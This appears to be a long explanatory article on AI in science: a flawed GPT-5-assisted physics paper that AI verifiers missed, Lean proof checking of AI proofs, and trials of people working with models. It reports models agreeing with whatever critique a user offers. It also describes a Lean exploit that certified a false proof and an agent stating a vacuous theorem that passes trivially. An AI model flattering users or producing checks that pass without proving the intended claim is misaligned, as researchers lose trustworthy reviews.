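|---|---|---|
| Local | O(x): passes | ⟨O(x)⟩O(x): passes |
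| Nonlocal | O(y)P(x): fails | ⟨O(y)⟩P(x): fails |
| Nonlocal, through the past only | G(x,y)O(y)P(x): fails | G(x,y)⟨O(y)⟩P(x): fails |

The two columns of results are identical. Local Hamiltonians satisfy the condition and nonlocal ones don't, whether they are linear or nonlinear. Weinberg's theory also satisfies the condition, though it is the best-known example of what the condition was supposed to exclude.

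Nicolas Gisin and Joseph Polchinski found the real obstruction in 1990 and 1991, and Oppenheim illustrates it with two entangled particles. Alice has one and Bob has the other, far away. If they measure the spins along the same direction, they always get opposite results. Suppose Bob's particle obeys a Hamiltonian of Weinberg's type,

H = λ⟨Z⟩Z

where λ is a constant and Z is the vertical spin, +1 for up and −1 for down. Before anyone measures, up and down are equally likely for Bob, so ⟨Z⟩ = 0 and H is zero. If Alice measures her particle and finds it up, Bob's is certainly down, ⟨Z⟩ becomes −1, and H is no longer zero. Alice has changed the law that governs Bob's particle, instantly and at any distance.

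Bob would not notice in this case, because the new Hamiltonian only turns the spin about the vertical axis, which has no effect on a spin that points straight down. But suppose that Alice measures along a line tilted 45 degrees from the vertical. Bob's spin then points one way or the other along that line. The two possibilities have opposite values of ⟨Z⟩, so they turn in opposite directions, and after a quarter turn the horizontal parts of both point the same way. If Bob measures along that horizontal direction, he finds the spin pointing that way with probability

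(1 + sin 45°) ÷ 2 ≈ 85%

If Alice does nothing, the probability is 50%. With enough pairs, Bob could therefore tell whether Alice had made her measurements, so she could signal to him faster than light.

Hsu's condition cannot detect this because it compares two small steps of ordinary evolution, and Alice's measurement is not such a step. The condition also does not involve entanglement.

### The dispute since then

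In a comment on Oppenheim's blog, Hsu replied that Kaplan and Rajendran's theory fails the new condition, perhaps because the condition is "more powerful than you think". He also wrote that physicists still propose nonlinear theories and that the question deserves a closer look from the standpoint of field theory. This fairly answers the complaint that Gisin and Polchinski had already settled the matter, but it does not explain why a test for nonlinear theories should give the same results for linear ones.

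Kajuri accepted Oppenheim's point but thought the condition could still be useful against theories like Kaplan and Rajendran's, where the nonlocality is hidden in the dependence on the state. He also objected that, as Charles Torre and Madhavan Varadarajan showed in the late 1990s, even the simplest quantum field in more than two dimensions cannot in general evolve between arbitrary slices of spacetime in the way the Tomonaga–Schwinger equation assumes. Their paper has more than 100 citations, but GPT-5 did not connect it with the problem. Hsu answered that their result concerns evolution between distant slices, while his condition concerns tiny steps.

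Lajos Diósi, a physicist in Budapest, published a formal reply in February 2026. *Comment on "Relativistic covariance and nonlinear quantum mechanics"* (Diósi, 2026) rejects the argument that Hsu had used against Weinberg's theory. Diósi also found an inconsistency that a short calculation exposes. Physicists can apply the full time evolution to either the state or the measured quantities, but Hsu's argument applied the same evolution to both. The two evolutions then cancel, so every average value stays constant, even in ordinary quantum theory.

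Diósi returned to the subject in September. Diósi (2026), in *Unitary equivalence of Schrödinger and Heisenberg pictures survives in nonlinear quantum mechanics*, shows why distant operations continue to commute. Once the initial state is fixed, the equation determines all later average values, so they can go into the Hamiltonian as ordinary numbers that vary with time. The evolution from that initial state is then an ordinary unitary operation U, which turns each quantity A into U†AU. Since UU† = 1,

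[U†AU, U†BU] = U†[A, B]U

and if the right-hand side is zero at the start, it stays zero.

Diósi and Oppenheim both think Hsu's argument fails, but they disagree about which principle Weinberg's local theory violates. Oppenheim writes that it violates the symmetry of relativity. Diósi says the symmetry survives but causality fails when people measure entangled particles.

The result for Kaplan and Rajendran's theory is also less secure than it looked. *A relativistic gravitisation of quantum theory?* (November 2026) describes the claim that nonlinear theories typically violate the condition as rebutted. It proposes a nonlinear theory of gravity in which the Hamiltonian at x also depends only on x's past. Moving "now" forward at y cannot change anything in the past of x, so the new term vanishes and the condition holds. Hsu had found that the term survives in Kaplan and Rajendran's theory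 because the pasts of x and y overlap. The new paper does not prove his calculation wrong, since the two theories are different. But if the same reasoning applies to Kaplan and Rajendran's theory, Gemini and Qwen-Max gave up a justified disagreement with GPT-5.

### Why so many reviews missed the flaw

Oppenheim (2025), in *We are in the era of Science Slop*, describes giving the published paper to GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. None of them identified the error until he pointed them towards it. Gemini called the paper a breakthrough, but changed its assessment as soon as he mentioned the earlier work. GPT-5.1 pointed out without help that the paper contributed nothing new, but did not identify that the test was the wrong one.

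Oppenheim had a similar experience with a paper by the physicists Aziz and Howl, who claimed that classical gravity can produce entanglement. A model praised the paper. When he told the model that the paper contained at least two significant mistakes, it could not find them, but after reading his group's critique it agreed that the paper was fatally flawed. These trials were informal, and Oppenheim does not say how often he repeated them. They do show why a model's agreement with a critique is poor evidence that it can find errors, since a model that tends to agree with its user might have accepted a mistaken critique just as readily.

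Human experts also found the flaw hard to see. In the first version of his post, Oppenheim wrote that he had no reason to doubt the mathematics and criticised the paper mainly as unnecessary. He added the more serious objection on 7 December, after a closer look. Woit (2025) writes in *Theoretical Physics Slop* that the paper is not obvious nonsense, and that only an expert in the field who examines it closely will find what is wrong.

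Hsu probably made the main mistake harder to find by telling the verifiers to look for errors in the equations and in the steps of the reasoning. The condition follows correctly from its assumptions, and the mistake was using it as a test for nonlinearity. Every verifier received the question and the proposed answer together, much as the officers on the *Royal Majesty* received every position from one GPS receiver. DeepSeek and Grok, which were added as verifiers, had different training but read the same argument.

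Repeating a review until the reviewers agree also weakens the evidence from their agreement. Suppose that three reviewers each wrongly accept a flawed result 30% of the time, and that their verdicts are unrelated. The chance that all three accept it in a single round is 0.3³, or 2.7%. If the author runs up to 20 rounds and stops as soon as all three accept, the chance rises to

1 − (1 − 0.027)²⁰ ≈ 42%

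This is too harsh on generate-and-verify, in which the first model revises its work between rounds and may remove real errors. But a laboratory should at least record how many rounds agreement took and the reviewers' earlier verdicts. Woit worries about authors doing something similar deliberately, by running a paper through an AI review tool and editing it repeatedly until it passes.

The paper itself contained a better check. Physicists had known since 1990 that Weinberg's theory allows signals faster than light, so any test meant to exclude such theories ought to reject it. Hsu's test did not, and he looked for another reason to reject the theory instead of asking whether he had the right test. A verifier could also have tried the condition on a linear but nonlocal Hamiltonian, as Oppenheim did. The two checks are like testing whether a smoke alarm sounds for smoke and stays silent for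 steam, and neither requires a reviewer to spot a subtle mistake in the text.

GPT-5 did much to cause the error, which Hsu, the referee and at least eight models missed. Accountability is simpler to assign, because Hsu wrote in the acknowledgements that he had checked all aspects of the paper and took full responsibility for its content. He also wrote there that he used the models mainly to check results, format the text and explore related work. He credited GPT-5 with the main idea only in the companion article, so someone who read only the journal paper would not have known to be especially careful about the choice of test.

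### Giving reviewers something to compare

A year later, Oppenheim himself used AI reviewers to assess a paper that claimed to have a quantum theory of gravity. Chandrasekaran, a Stanford physicist, had written it with GPT-6 Astra and released it on 25 November 2026. In *Has AI come for quantum gravity?*, Oppenheim (2026) describes asking a group of Claude agents to list the obstacles that earlier researchers had met with the paper's approach, and then check whether the paper made progress on each. The agents listed 21. By their count, the paper solves one minor obstacle, sidesteps seven, assumes away six and does not mention the other seven.

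Here the reviewers had a standard from outside the paper, the known obstacles to nonlinear quantum theory. A list of these would have had Gisin and Polchinski's result near the top, and a reviewer would then have had to ask whether Hsu's condition captures it. Such a list also makes omissions visible, which a line-by-line check tends to miss because no line is wrong.

Several things had changed since 2025: the models were newer, there were many reviewers, they came from a different developer than the author's model, and their task was more specific. Oppenheim already doubted the paper and knew the field well enough to judge the overall verdict, though he had not checked every detail of the agents' work. We can't tell from this single case which of the changes mattered, or how many false objections the same agents would raise against a sound paper.

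False objections are a real drawback of automatic checking. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Sous, 2026) reports an audit of six physics benchmarks, in which faculty and graduate researchers reviewed the questions, the reference solutions and the models' answers. Of 250 answers marked wrong, only 12 were physics errors by the model, according to The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026). Most of the others were marked wrong because of faulty grading, incorrect reference solutions or unclear questions. After the experts corrected or removed the flawed questions, the average score of GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 47.3% to 78.7% on one benchmark and from 61.0% to 87.2% on another.

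The audit shows that an outside standard can itself be wrong, but because it covered only answers marked wrong, it can't show how many wrong answers the graders accepted. The scores suggest that current models calculate very well when someone has posed the problem clearly. GPT-5's mistake in Hsu's paper was different because the model itself had chosen which condition to calculate.

In another collaboration, described by Harvard Gazette (2026), four physicists began with a fixed question and were stuck until GPT-5.2 Pro proposed an answer. An internal OpenAI model then proved it in a 12-hour run, and the physicists spent a week breaking down the solution, checking the calculations by hand and writing the paper. Both models came from OpenAI, but the physicists did not rely on their agreement. Mathematicians can leave some of this work to a proof checker, but Oppenheim notes that physics has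 no equivalent, because a correct derivation may still start from the wrong assumptions about nature.

AI feedback before publication may also be useful without being reliable enough to replace a referee. The organisers of STOC 2026, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, offered authors comments from a version of Gemini adapted for mathematical rigour. A commenter on Woit's blog reports that the authors' responses were strongly positive. This suggests that the comments saved people time, but it does not show how many errors remained. Authors can judge each objection before acting on it, so a false alarm takes up a few minutes of their time rather than leading to a rejected paper.

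To compare ways of reviewing, a laboratory could take a set of sound papers and make a second version of each with one planted flaw. Some flaws should be algebraic slips, and others should be like Hsu's, with correct algebra but the wrong test. Reviewing models, some from the same developer as the model that wrote the paper and some from other developers, would read both versions, sometimes knowing which model wrote the paper and sometimes not. One group would receive Hsu's short instructions, another would have to argue that the main claim is false, and a third, before seeing the paper, would list known results that the claim must reproduce.

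The laboratory should count the flaws each group finds, the objections it raises to sound papers, and how often two reviewers miss the same flaw. The last count matters most when deciding whether to pay for another reviewer. The Purdue researchers reported that a panel of nine models can be worth only about two independent votes, so a tenth model with the same instructions may add less than one physicist who asks what result the test gives for a theory already known to be wrong.

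## AI proofs in mathematics: what a proof checker verifies and what people must

The models that reviewed Hsu's paper could judge its argument only by reading it. A mathematician can also submit a proof to a proof checker such as Lean, a program that tests whether every step follows from the rules. Such checking matters more now that AI systems produce proofs faster than people can read them. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solve 372 open problems. In *Open No More*, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow (2026) lists results and marks only some of them as formalized in Lean. A proof checker can establish that a proof is valid, but a person still has to make sure that it proves the intended statement.

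### Four results and who checked them

In 1946 Paul Erdős conjectured that a slightly skewed square grid is close to the best way to arrange points so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. An internal OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026 by finding arrangements with far more such pairs. Nine mathematicians from outside the company read the proof. In *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues give a shorter version that they verified themselves and trace its main ideas to earlier work in number theory.

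The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that use polynomials to turn one point into another. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches space near each point. Terence Tao explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that if the determinant is never zero, the map can be reversed near every point. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, a single polynomial map reverses the original map everywhere. For example, (x, y) → (x + y², y) has determinant 1, and (u, v) → (u − v², v) reverses it.

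In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three variables, which he had found with the model Claude Fable. To check it, you calculate the map's Jacobian determinant and confirm that the map sends two different points to the same point. Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution* does this with a few lines of computer algebra. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) also confirmed it in the proof checker Isabelle, and Lean versions appeared the same day.

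The Exponential Time Hypothesis is about a puzzle called 3-SAT. There are n switches and a list of rules, each of which names three switches and a position for each. A rule is satisfied if at least one of its switches is in the named position, and the question is whether some setting satisfies every rule. The hypothesis was that, for some fixed c > 0, every method needs time of at least 2^(cn). OpenAI's AI found an algorithm whose running time is, apart from a smaller factor,

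2^(O(n log log n ÷ √log n))

Because log log n ÷ √log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, this eventually falls below 2^(cn) for any c. The result came with a Lean proof. Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that Anthropic released its own proof and that Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler ones within days.

The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture implies that on most random inputs, an ordinary computer can answer a yes-or-no question without reading exponentially more of the input than a quantum computer would. Physical Superintelligence's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) reports that the startup's research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, found a proof on the third day of a run. The proof checker Lean accepted the proof. Four researchers who had proved a special case in August then read it and wrote an explanation for other experts.

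Scott Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, writes that he has not yet understood the proof of his own conjecture. He believes it because it has a Lean certificate and experts have gone through it. He had reason to be careful, since an attempted solution he blogged about in 2019 turned out to be wrong. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект за три дні довів математичну гіпотезу* (2026) also mentions a check by the mathematician Jim Halverson. His check is weaker evidence than the four researchers' reading because he was one of the project's leaders.

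Someone who doubts the Jacobian counterexample can repeat the calculation in a minute. They would need to know a good deal of number theory to check the unit distance proof by reading it, and most people will rely on the nine mathematicians instead. They can check a Lean proof by running the program themselves, but they have to know what it has checked.

### Definitions, a statement, a proof and a kernel

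A formal proof starts with definitions, which fix the meaning of words and symbols such as "prime" or "+". The statement then expresses the theorem in terms of those definitions, and the proof derives the statement step by step from the definitions, axioms and earlier theorems.

People and AI systems can use elaborate software to find the steps of a proof. Lean translates the proof into a much simpler language and passes it to the kernel, a small program that tests each step. *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains that keeping the kernel small makes the system more trustworthy, because nobody has to trust the software that produced the proof. The test is the same whether a person or a language model wrote the proof. The kernel therefore checks a model's reasoning independently, which a second language model may not do.

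Formal proof checking is a great help with AI proofs, which are often wrong. In one collection of AI answers to problems posed by Erdős, 137 were fundamentally flawed and 63 were technically correct. Joseph Myers argues in the Zulip Chat Archive (2026), a record of discussions among Lean users, that formalizing the answers could separate the flawed ones from the correct ones but would not help much in deciding which results are interesting.

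A formal proof also reduces how much people have to read. Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines of Lean code. A reader who trusts the kernel can skip nearly all of them and focus on the statement and the definitions it uses.

The Lean manual separates the question of whether a theorem has a valid proof from the question of what the theorem means. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes several levels of checking, which leave a reader with these things to trust:

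| What must be right | What could go wrong | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The formal statement | It is easier than the intended problem, or simply different | Someone who knows the problem reads it |
| The definitions | A familiar word or symbol has an unexpected meaning | The same person looks up each definition the statement uses |
| The axioms | An extra assumption makes false statements provable | A Lean command lists every axiom behind the proof |
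| The kernel | A bug lets an invalid step through | A separately written kernel repeats the check |

The manual puts unreviewed AI proofs in the same category as malicious code, which may exploit bugs or mislead the user. When the stakes are high, it recommends that a person write the theorem statement in a separate, trusted file. A tool called comparator then builds the AI's proof in isolation, checks it with one or more kernels, and confirms that it proves the theorem in the trusted file. The user must still trust, among other things, the tool itself and the consistency of Lean's logic.

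The security company Trail of Bits showed in September 2026 why the list of axioms matters. Lean can run a calculation as ordinary compiled code, which is faster, and accept the answer as an axiom. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a function that extracts part of a text. At one extremely distant position, the function's logical definition gave an empty text, but the compiled code returned the whole text. Lean could therefore prove that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and every statement follows from a contradiction. The company used this contradiction to write a nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines, and Lean displayed the blue check marks that normally mean a theorem is proved.

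The contradiction came from the false axiom, not from a mistake in the kernel. When the company had Lean list the axioms, a fourth appeared next to the three standard ones. That list would have given anyone who saw it a reason to look further, which the check marks alone would not have done. Lean's developers closed the issue within five days.

### When 2 − 3 equals 0

No amount of checking by the kernel will find an error in the statement. In Lean, a natural number is either zero or the successor of another natural number, so there is nothing below zero. Subtraction must nevertheless give a natural number for every pair. It takes away one at a time and stays at zero when it gets there:

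2 − 1 = 1, 2 − 2 = 0, 2 − 3 = 0

Suppose a laboratory wants a proof that its ordering software never exceeds the budget. An AI agent calls the budget a and the cost of the orders b, and writes the statement "for all natural numbers a and b, a − b ≥ 0". Lean accepts a very short proof. But the statement would still be true if the software had spent £3 million from a budget of £2 million, because no natural number is negative. The agent should have stated that b ≤ a for every set of orders the software can place, which would need a proof about the software.

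The same convention can make a true claim false. In ordinary arithmetic, (a − b) + b = a always holds, but in Lean's natural numbers it fails for a = 2 and b = 3, because 2 − 3 is 0 and 0 + 3 = 3.

*Formalization of Erdős problems*, by the mathematician Boris Alexeev, describes several such mistakes that he came across while using Aristotle, Harmonic's AI system for writing Lean proofs. In Problem 480, somebody had written m ≠ 0 instead of n ≠ 0. Aristotle found a counterexample that relied on this slip and on a "junk value", an arbitrary answer like the zero in 2 − 3 = 0. Problem 56 lacked a hypothesis that mathematicians had taken for granted. Its genuine counterexample, from 1994, has a parameter equal to 212, but Aristotle found a trivial one with numbers as small as 2.

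Both counterexamples were so simple that they revealed the mistake. An accidental proof of a statement everyone hoped was true might not raise the same suspicion.

Different formal statements can also go by the same name. The unit distance conjecture has at least two formal refutations of different strengths. A Lean project listed on Reservoir, a registry of Lean packages, proves that for every C there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with more than

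n^(1 + C ÷ log log n)

unit-distance pairs. This is exactly the negation of what Erdős conjectured in 1946. A stronger version requires n^(1 + δ) pairs for some fixed δ > 0. It is stronger because C ÷ log log n shrinks towards zero, so for large n it is always smaller than δ. The project's description explains which version it proves and lists the axioms, which is good practice.

The computer scientist Stefan Szeider did this kind of reading for the Exponential Time Hypothesis in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, the day after OpenAI's announcement. He compared the Lean statement with the intended result but did not assess the proof. He found the statement correct, though for a slower algorithm than the one in the paper's main theorem. The slower algorithm is still fast enough to refute the hypothesis.

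### An AI proof of the easier problem

One night in November 2025, Alexeev left Aristotle working on several open Erdős problems. By morning it had proved Problem 124, which Erdős had listed as open in two collections in 1997. When the news reached the Lean community, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard first asked for someone who knew the problem to confirm that the formal statement was right.

Thomas Bloom, who runs the website where mathematicians track these problems, replied in the Zulip Chat Archive's *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), confirming that the proof is correct and solves a problem Erdős had posed. But there were two versions of the problem, and Aristotle had solved the easier one. Its proof appeared to have no bearing on the harder version, which Erdős had published with three colleagues in 1996.

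The problem is about adding up distinct powers of a few fixed numbers, such as 3, 4 and 7. In the easier version, each of the three can contribute 1, its zeroth power. The available numbers are then

1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27, 49, …

Each number is at most one more than the sum of all the numbers before it. For example, the numbers before 49 add up to 69. If you can make every total from 0 to 69 with them, adding 49 extends this to every total up to 118, and so on forever.

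This never breaks down. For any number x in the list, the smaller powers of d add up to at least (x − 1) ÷ (d − 1). For 3, 4 and 7 together, that makes at least

(x − 1)(1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6) = x − 1

so x is never too large. The harder version leaves out the smallest powers. Without the three 1s, no combination gives a total of 1 or 2, and the argument cannot start.

Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Tao as explaining that Erdős omitted a key hypothesis in 1997, which made the problem follow from a known result. Bloom thinks Erdős may have miswritten the problem, but says this is speculation and Erdős may simply have overlooked the easy argument. If Erdős did miswrite it, the error was human and came 28 years before the proof, and Aristotle and Lean both worked correctly on the problem as written. People found the mismatch because they knew the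 1996 paper.

A misstated problem can also distort a measurement of AI. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, tests whether AI systems can prove or disprove 68 open Erdős problems in Lean, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, or about two problems. One misstated problem with a trivial solution could have raised that score by half.

### Valid proofs that few people understand

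In *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls that his doctoral adviser asked him in 1985 to read a difficult new proof by Johan Håstad. Fortnow worked through it for many hours until he felt that he had checked every step. His adviser then stopped him and asked for the intuition behind the proof, and Fortnow "had nothing".

Mathematicians using Lean are in a similar position, but with a much better check of the steps. Russell Impagliazzo, one of the two people who proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, was among the outside experts who received OpenAI's refutation before its release. According to Xu Yue (2026) in *China Science Daily*, Impagliazzo found the first version impossible to read, so the group prepared a clearer one. The group still plans to write a fully readable proof and hold review meetings into 2027. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*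 calls such manuscripts a form of "raw research data".

People need to understand a result to know what follows from it. For example, Szeider calculated that OpenAI's faster algorithm for 3-SAT, which refuted the hypothesis, just tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2^131071 switches and rules. No computer could store a larger input. The formula gives some idea why the shortcut doesn't help on smaller inputs. With logarithms to base 2, log log n ÷ √log n is still about 0.97 for a million switches, and it falls to about 0.05 only when n reaches 2^131071. An engineer who heard only that there was a shortcut for 3-SAT could easily expect faster software.

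The Aaronson–Ambainis theorem was misunderstood in the opposite way. Aaronson complains that a computer scientist told 137,000 followers that it had ended the dream of quantum supremacy. The theorem rules out one type of quantum advantage, which Aaronson had already conjectured did not exist. It does not affect the quantum algorithm for factoring large numbers, which works on inputs with a hidden pattern. The Lean certificate could not have prevented this mistake, because the mistake was about what the theorem implies.

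Understanding also gives mathematicians methods they can use elsewhere. Several experts whom OpenAI consulted told Scientific American (*OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*) that proving Erdős right about unit distances would have been mathematically richer than finding a counterexample. The Jacobian counterexample is easy to confirm, but nobody has fully explained it. *Jacobian Conjecture*, by Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, accounts for which combinations of variables appear in the map but leaves their coefficients as an open problem.

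Even before AI, mathematicians relied on some results they did not fully understand. Fortnow gave up on fully understanding several famous proofs and trusted their authors and other readers. A Lean certificate would have given him better grounds for trusting the proofs.

It might also have made him a worse reader of the proofs he did master. He assumes a new proof is wrong until he is convinced otherwise, and he says that working through early versions of some theorems this way forced him to understand them well. A certificate removes most of the reason for that suspicion. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, for instance, the computer scientist Henry Yuen presumes that an AI proof of one of his favourite open problems is correct, and mentions that there is supposedly a Lean formalization. Yuen proved a weaker version in 2016 and writes that he learned a lot of mathematics from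 the problem. A student who starts from a certified answer may need another reason to do that work.

The pace of AI proofs makes it harder for people to review them. In November 2026, Anthropic proved the generalized Riemann hypothesis. Later that month, as Aaronson reports in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI released separate proofs of another famous conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, on the same day. Two separate proofs are good evidence that a theorem is true, but they give people two proofs to read instead of one.

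Some theorists want universities to reward people for reading proofs. *How Will We Judge?* (Fortnow, 2026) describes a statement by theory faculty proposing that hiring committees consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, and test more thoroughly than before whether the candidate understands them. A committee could do this by asking for a talk at a blackboard. A successful talk would show that one more person understands the proof, and someone who can explain a theorem without notes is also well placed to notice an error in its formal statement.

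### Why a proof checker cannot certify an experiment

A laboratory could use Lean to prove that a trend line fits a table of lake temperatures. The proof would be as certain as any in mathematics, but it would take the table as given, and no definition or axiom could show which days were missing.

Mathematicians can settle what an object is by defining it, but chemists have no comparable way to settle which atoms are in a powder. Even if the A-Lab's software had come with a formal proof that it found the best match among all the compounds on its list, the powder might still have been a disordered compound missing from that list. Anyone can rerun a Lean proof and get the same answer, whereas a chemist who repeats an experiment needs a new sample, and a new measurement may overturn the old result.

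Formal proof can still guard against errors in the steps that a computer carries out. The researcher in the lake study could have required that every reading in the raw log appear either in the analysed table or in a list of exclusions, with a reason for each exclusion. An AI agent could then have written a proof, for Lean to check, that the script meets this requirement for any log. The dropped days would all have been on the list, but the researcher would still have had to notice that most of them were cold.

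## Trials of people and models together: what a capability assessment should measure

Most assessments of AI models test the model by itself, so they do not measure whether people would notice a mistake like the one in the lake study. In a smaller number of trials, people work with a model and the evaluators score what they produce together. The joint score has often been much lower than the model's score when tested alone.

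### Three tests and two kinds of gain

In the simplest test, evaluators ask a model questions and mark its answers. In a second, they give the same model tools and a scaffold, which is software that lets it read files, run code and decide what to do next. In a third, people do the task with the model's help, and the evaluators mark their work.

A scaffold can matter as much as the model. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, tested agents on 39 tasks that required rerunning a published paper's code and reporting a result. GPT-5.4 solved 51% of the tasks with one scaffold and 95% with another. Claude Opus 4.6 solved all 39 with the scaffold that gave GPT-5.4 its lower score. Part of the difference came from how agents responded when the paper's code failed to run. Agents that found and fixed the fault succeeded 95% of the time, while those that rewrote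 the code from scratch succeeded 68% of the time. The scaffolds differed in how often they led a model to fix the code or rewrite it, so neither of GPT-5.4's scores measures the model alone.

The third test needs two baselines. Let H be the score of people alone, A the score of the model alone (with its tools) and J the joint score. Then

gain over people alone = J − H

gain over the better partner = J − max(H, A)

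Suppose doctors diagnose 60% of a set of cases correctly, a model 80%, and doctors using the model 75%. Doctors do 15 points better with the model than without it, but 5 points worse than the model alone. A hospital that would never let a model diagnose by itself may be satisfied with the 15-point gain, but one deciding whether doctors or the model should make the final diagnosis also needs to know about the 5-point loss.

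Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, use the ratios J ÷ H and J ÷ max(H, A) instead of differences. Ratios make it easier to compare tasks with different scales, but they can rank gains differently. A rise from 1% to 5% is a fivefold gain of 4 points, while a rise from 50% to 90% is a 1.8-fold gain of 40 points. If nobody succeeds without the model, J ÷ H is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that the model lets people do something they could not do before. A small trial can easily produce this warning by chance. If 2% of unaided people could do the task, a control group of 50 would have no successes 36% of the time.

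Older experiments suggest that it is hard for people and AI together to outperform the better of the two. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that had measured people alone, AI alone and both together. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) reports that the combinations did worse on average than the better partner, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. They tended to outperform the better partner when that partner was human and to fall short when it was the AI. Few of these experiments used language models, so the averages are out of date. But the pattern is still concerning because models are now the better partner in many more tasks.

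### What trials since 2025 have found

*Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean et al., 2025) reports a trial with 1,298 people in Britain and ten medical scenarios. Participants had to say what condition the patient might have and what to do about it. Some used one of three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used any source they liked. The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than the control group.

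The gain over the better partner was therefore about −60 points or worse. Participants often described their symptoms incompletely, and some left a correct condition out of their answer after the model had named it. The final answer depended on the user's description and the user's conclusion as well as the model's knowledge, and that knowledge was often lost at these two steps. A benchmark that gives the model a complete description and scores the model's own answer tests neither step.

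In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker and colleagues (2025) at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, took 246 real tasks from 16 experienced developers who knew their projects well, and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, though they had expected it to save 24% of their time and afterwards believed it had saved 20%. Their mistake is a reason to be careful with surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them, including the one in which scientists reported saving about seven hours a week.

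In the largest laboratory trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Participants had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that model the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half had the internet without AI. The other half had the internet and the leading models of summer 2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off.

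Only 5.2% of the group with models (four people) completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group (five people), so the difference means very little. Growing cells was the easiest of the three tasks, and 68.8% of the group with models succeeded at it, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. That difference might also be due to chance (P = 0.059). Hong and colleagues broke the work into 22 smaller steps and found that, for 21 of them, a larger share of the group with models succeeded. In an analysis they added afterwards, they estimated that a model made success in a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

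The participants had trouble getting accurate help with the harder tasks. When the task was assembling DNA, models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and a novice may not know enough to recognise this. The group with models submitted its first requests for materials sooner but was no more likely to ask for the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a manual technique is easier to learn by watching somebody do it.

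Novices gained far more when they could do the whole task on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports a study with eight sets of biology problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Experts with the internet but no models also attempted four of the sets, and the novices with models did better than the experts on three of them. However, the models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the gain over the better partner was often negative.

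The most relevant trial for research teams is one of the smallest. Nadgir and colleagues tested themselves as well as agents. Five of them, all with master's degrees in data science, tried to reproduce one result from each of 20 published papers, making 25 attempts by hand and 25 with an agent running GPT-5.4. The attempts by hand took 2.11 times as long, and five of those attempts reached the three-hour limit without producing a result, while none of the attempts with the agent did.

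In 19 of the study's 25 sessions, the agent did all the work after the person started it. In another, it made major errors and needed redirecting. But the study had no verified answers to compare the results with, so it measured speed, not correctness. If the agent had used the wrong version of a dataset in one of those 19 sessions and nobody had noticed, the session would still have counted as fast and trouble-free.

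| Trial | Models | Gain over people alone | Gain over the better partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public, medical scenarios | 2024 | None | About −60 points or worse |
| Experienced programmers | Early 2025 | Negative: 19% slower | Not tested |
| Novices, laboratory work | Mid-2025 | −1.4 points, uncertain | Not tested |
| Novices, biology on a computer | Several | 4.16 times as accurate | Often negative |
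| Data scientists, reproducing results | GPT-5.4 | About twice as fast | Not tested |

The newest model in the table has one of the best results, but this does not establish progress, because the tasks and the people differ as much as the models do. The speed trials also did not show whether the work was correct. Current models are much stronger than most of those in the table, so the medical trial cannot show how people would do with a 2026 model, although a better model would not by itself make people describe their symptoms more fully.

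### Tasks that agents complete unaided

In November 2026 OpenAI published *The jagged frontier*, a second report on its own research, which estimates how often agents finish a task without human intervention. The estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*, 2026).

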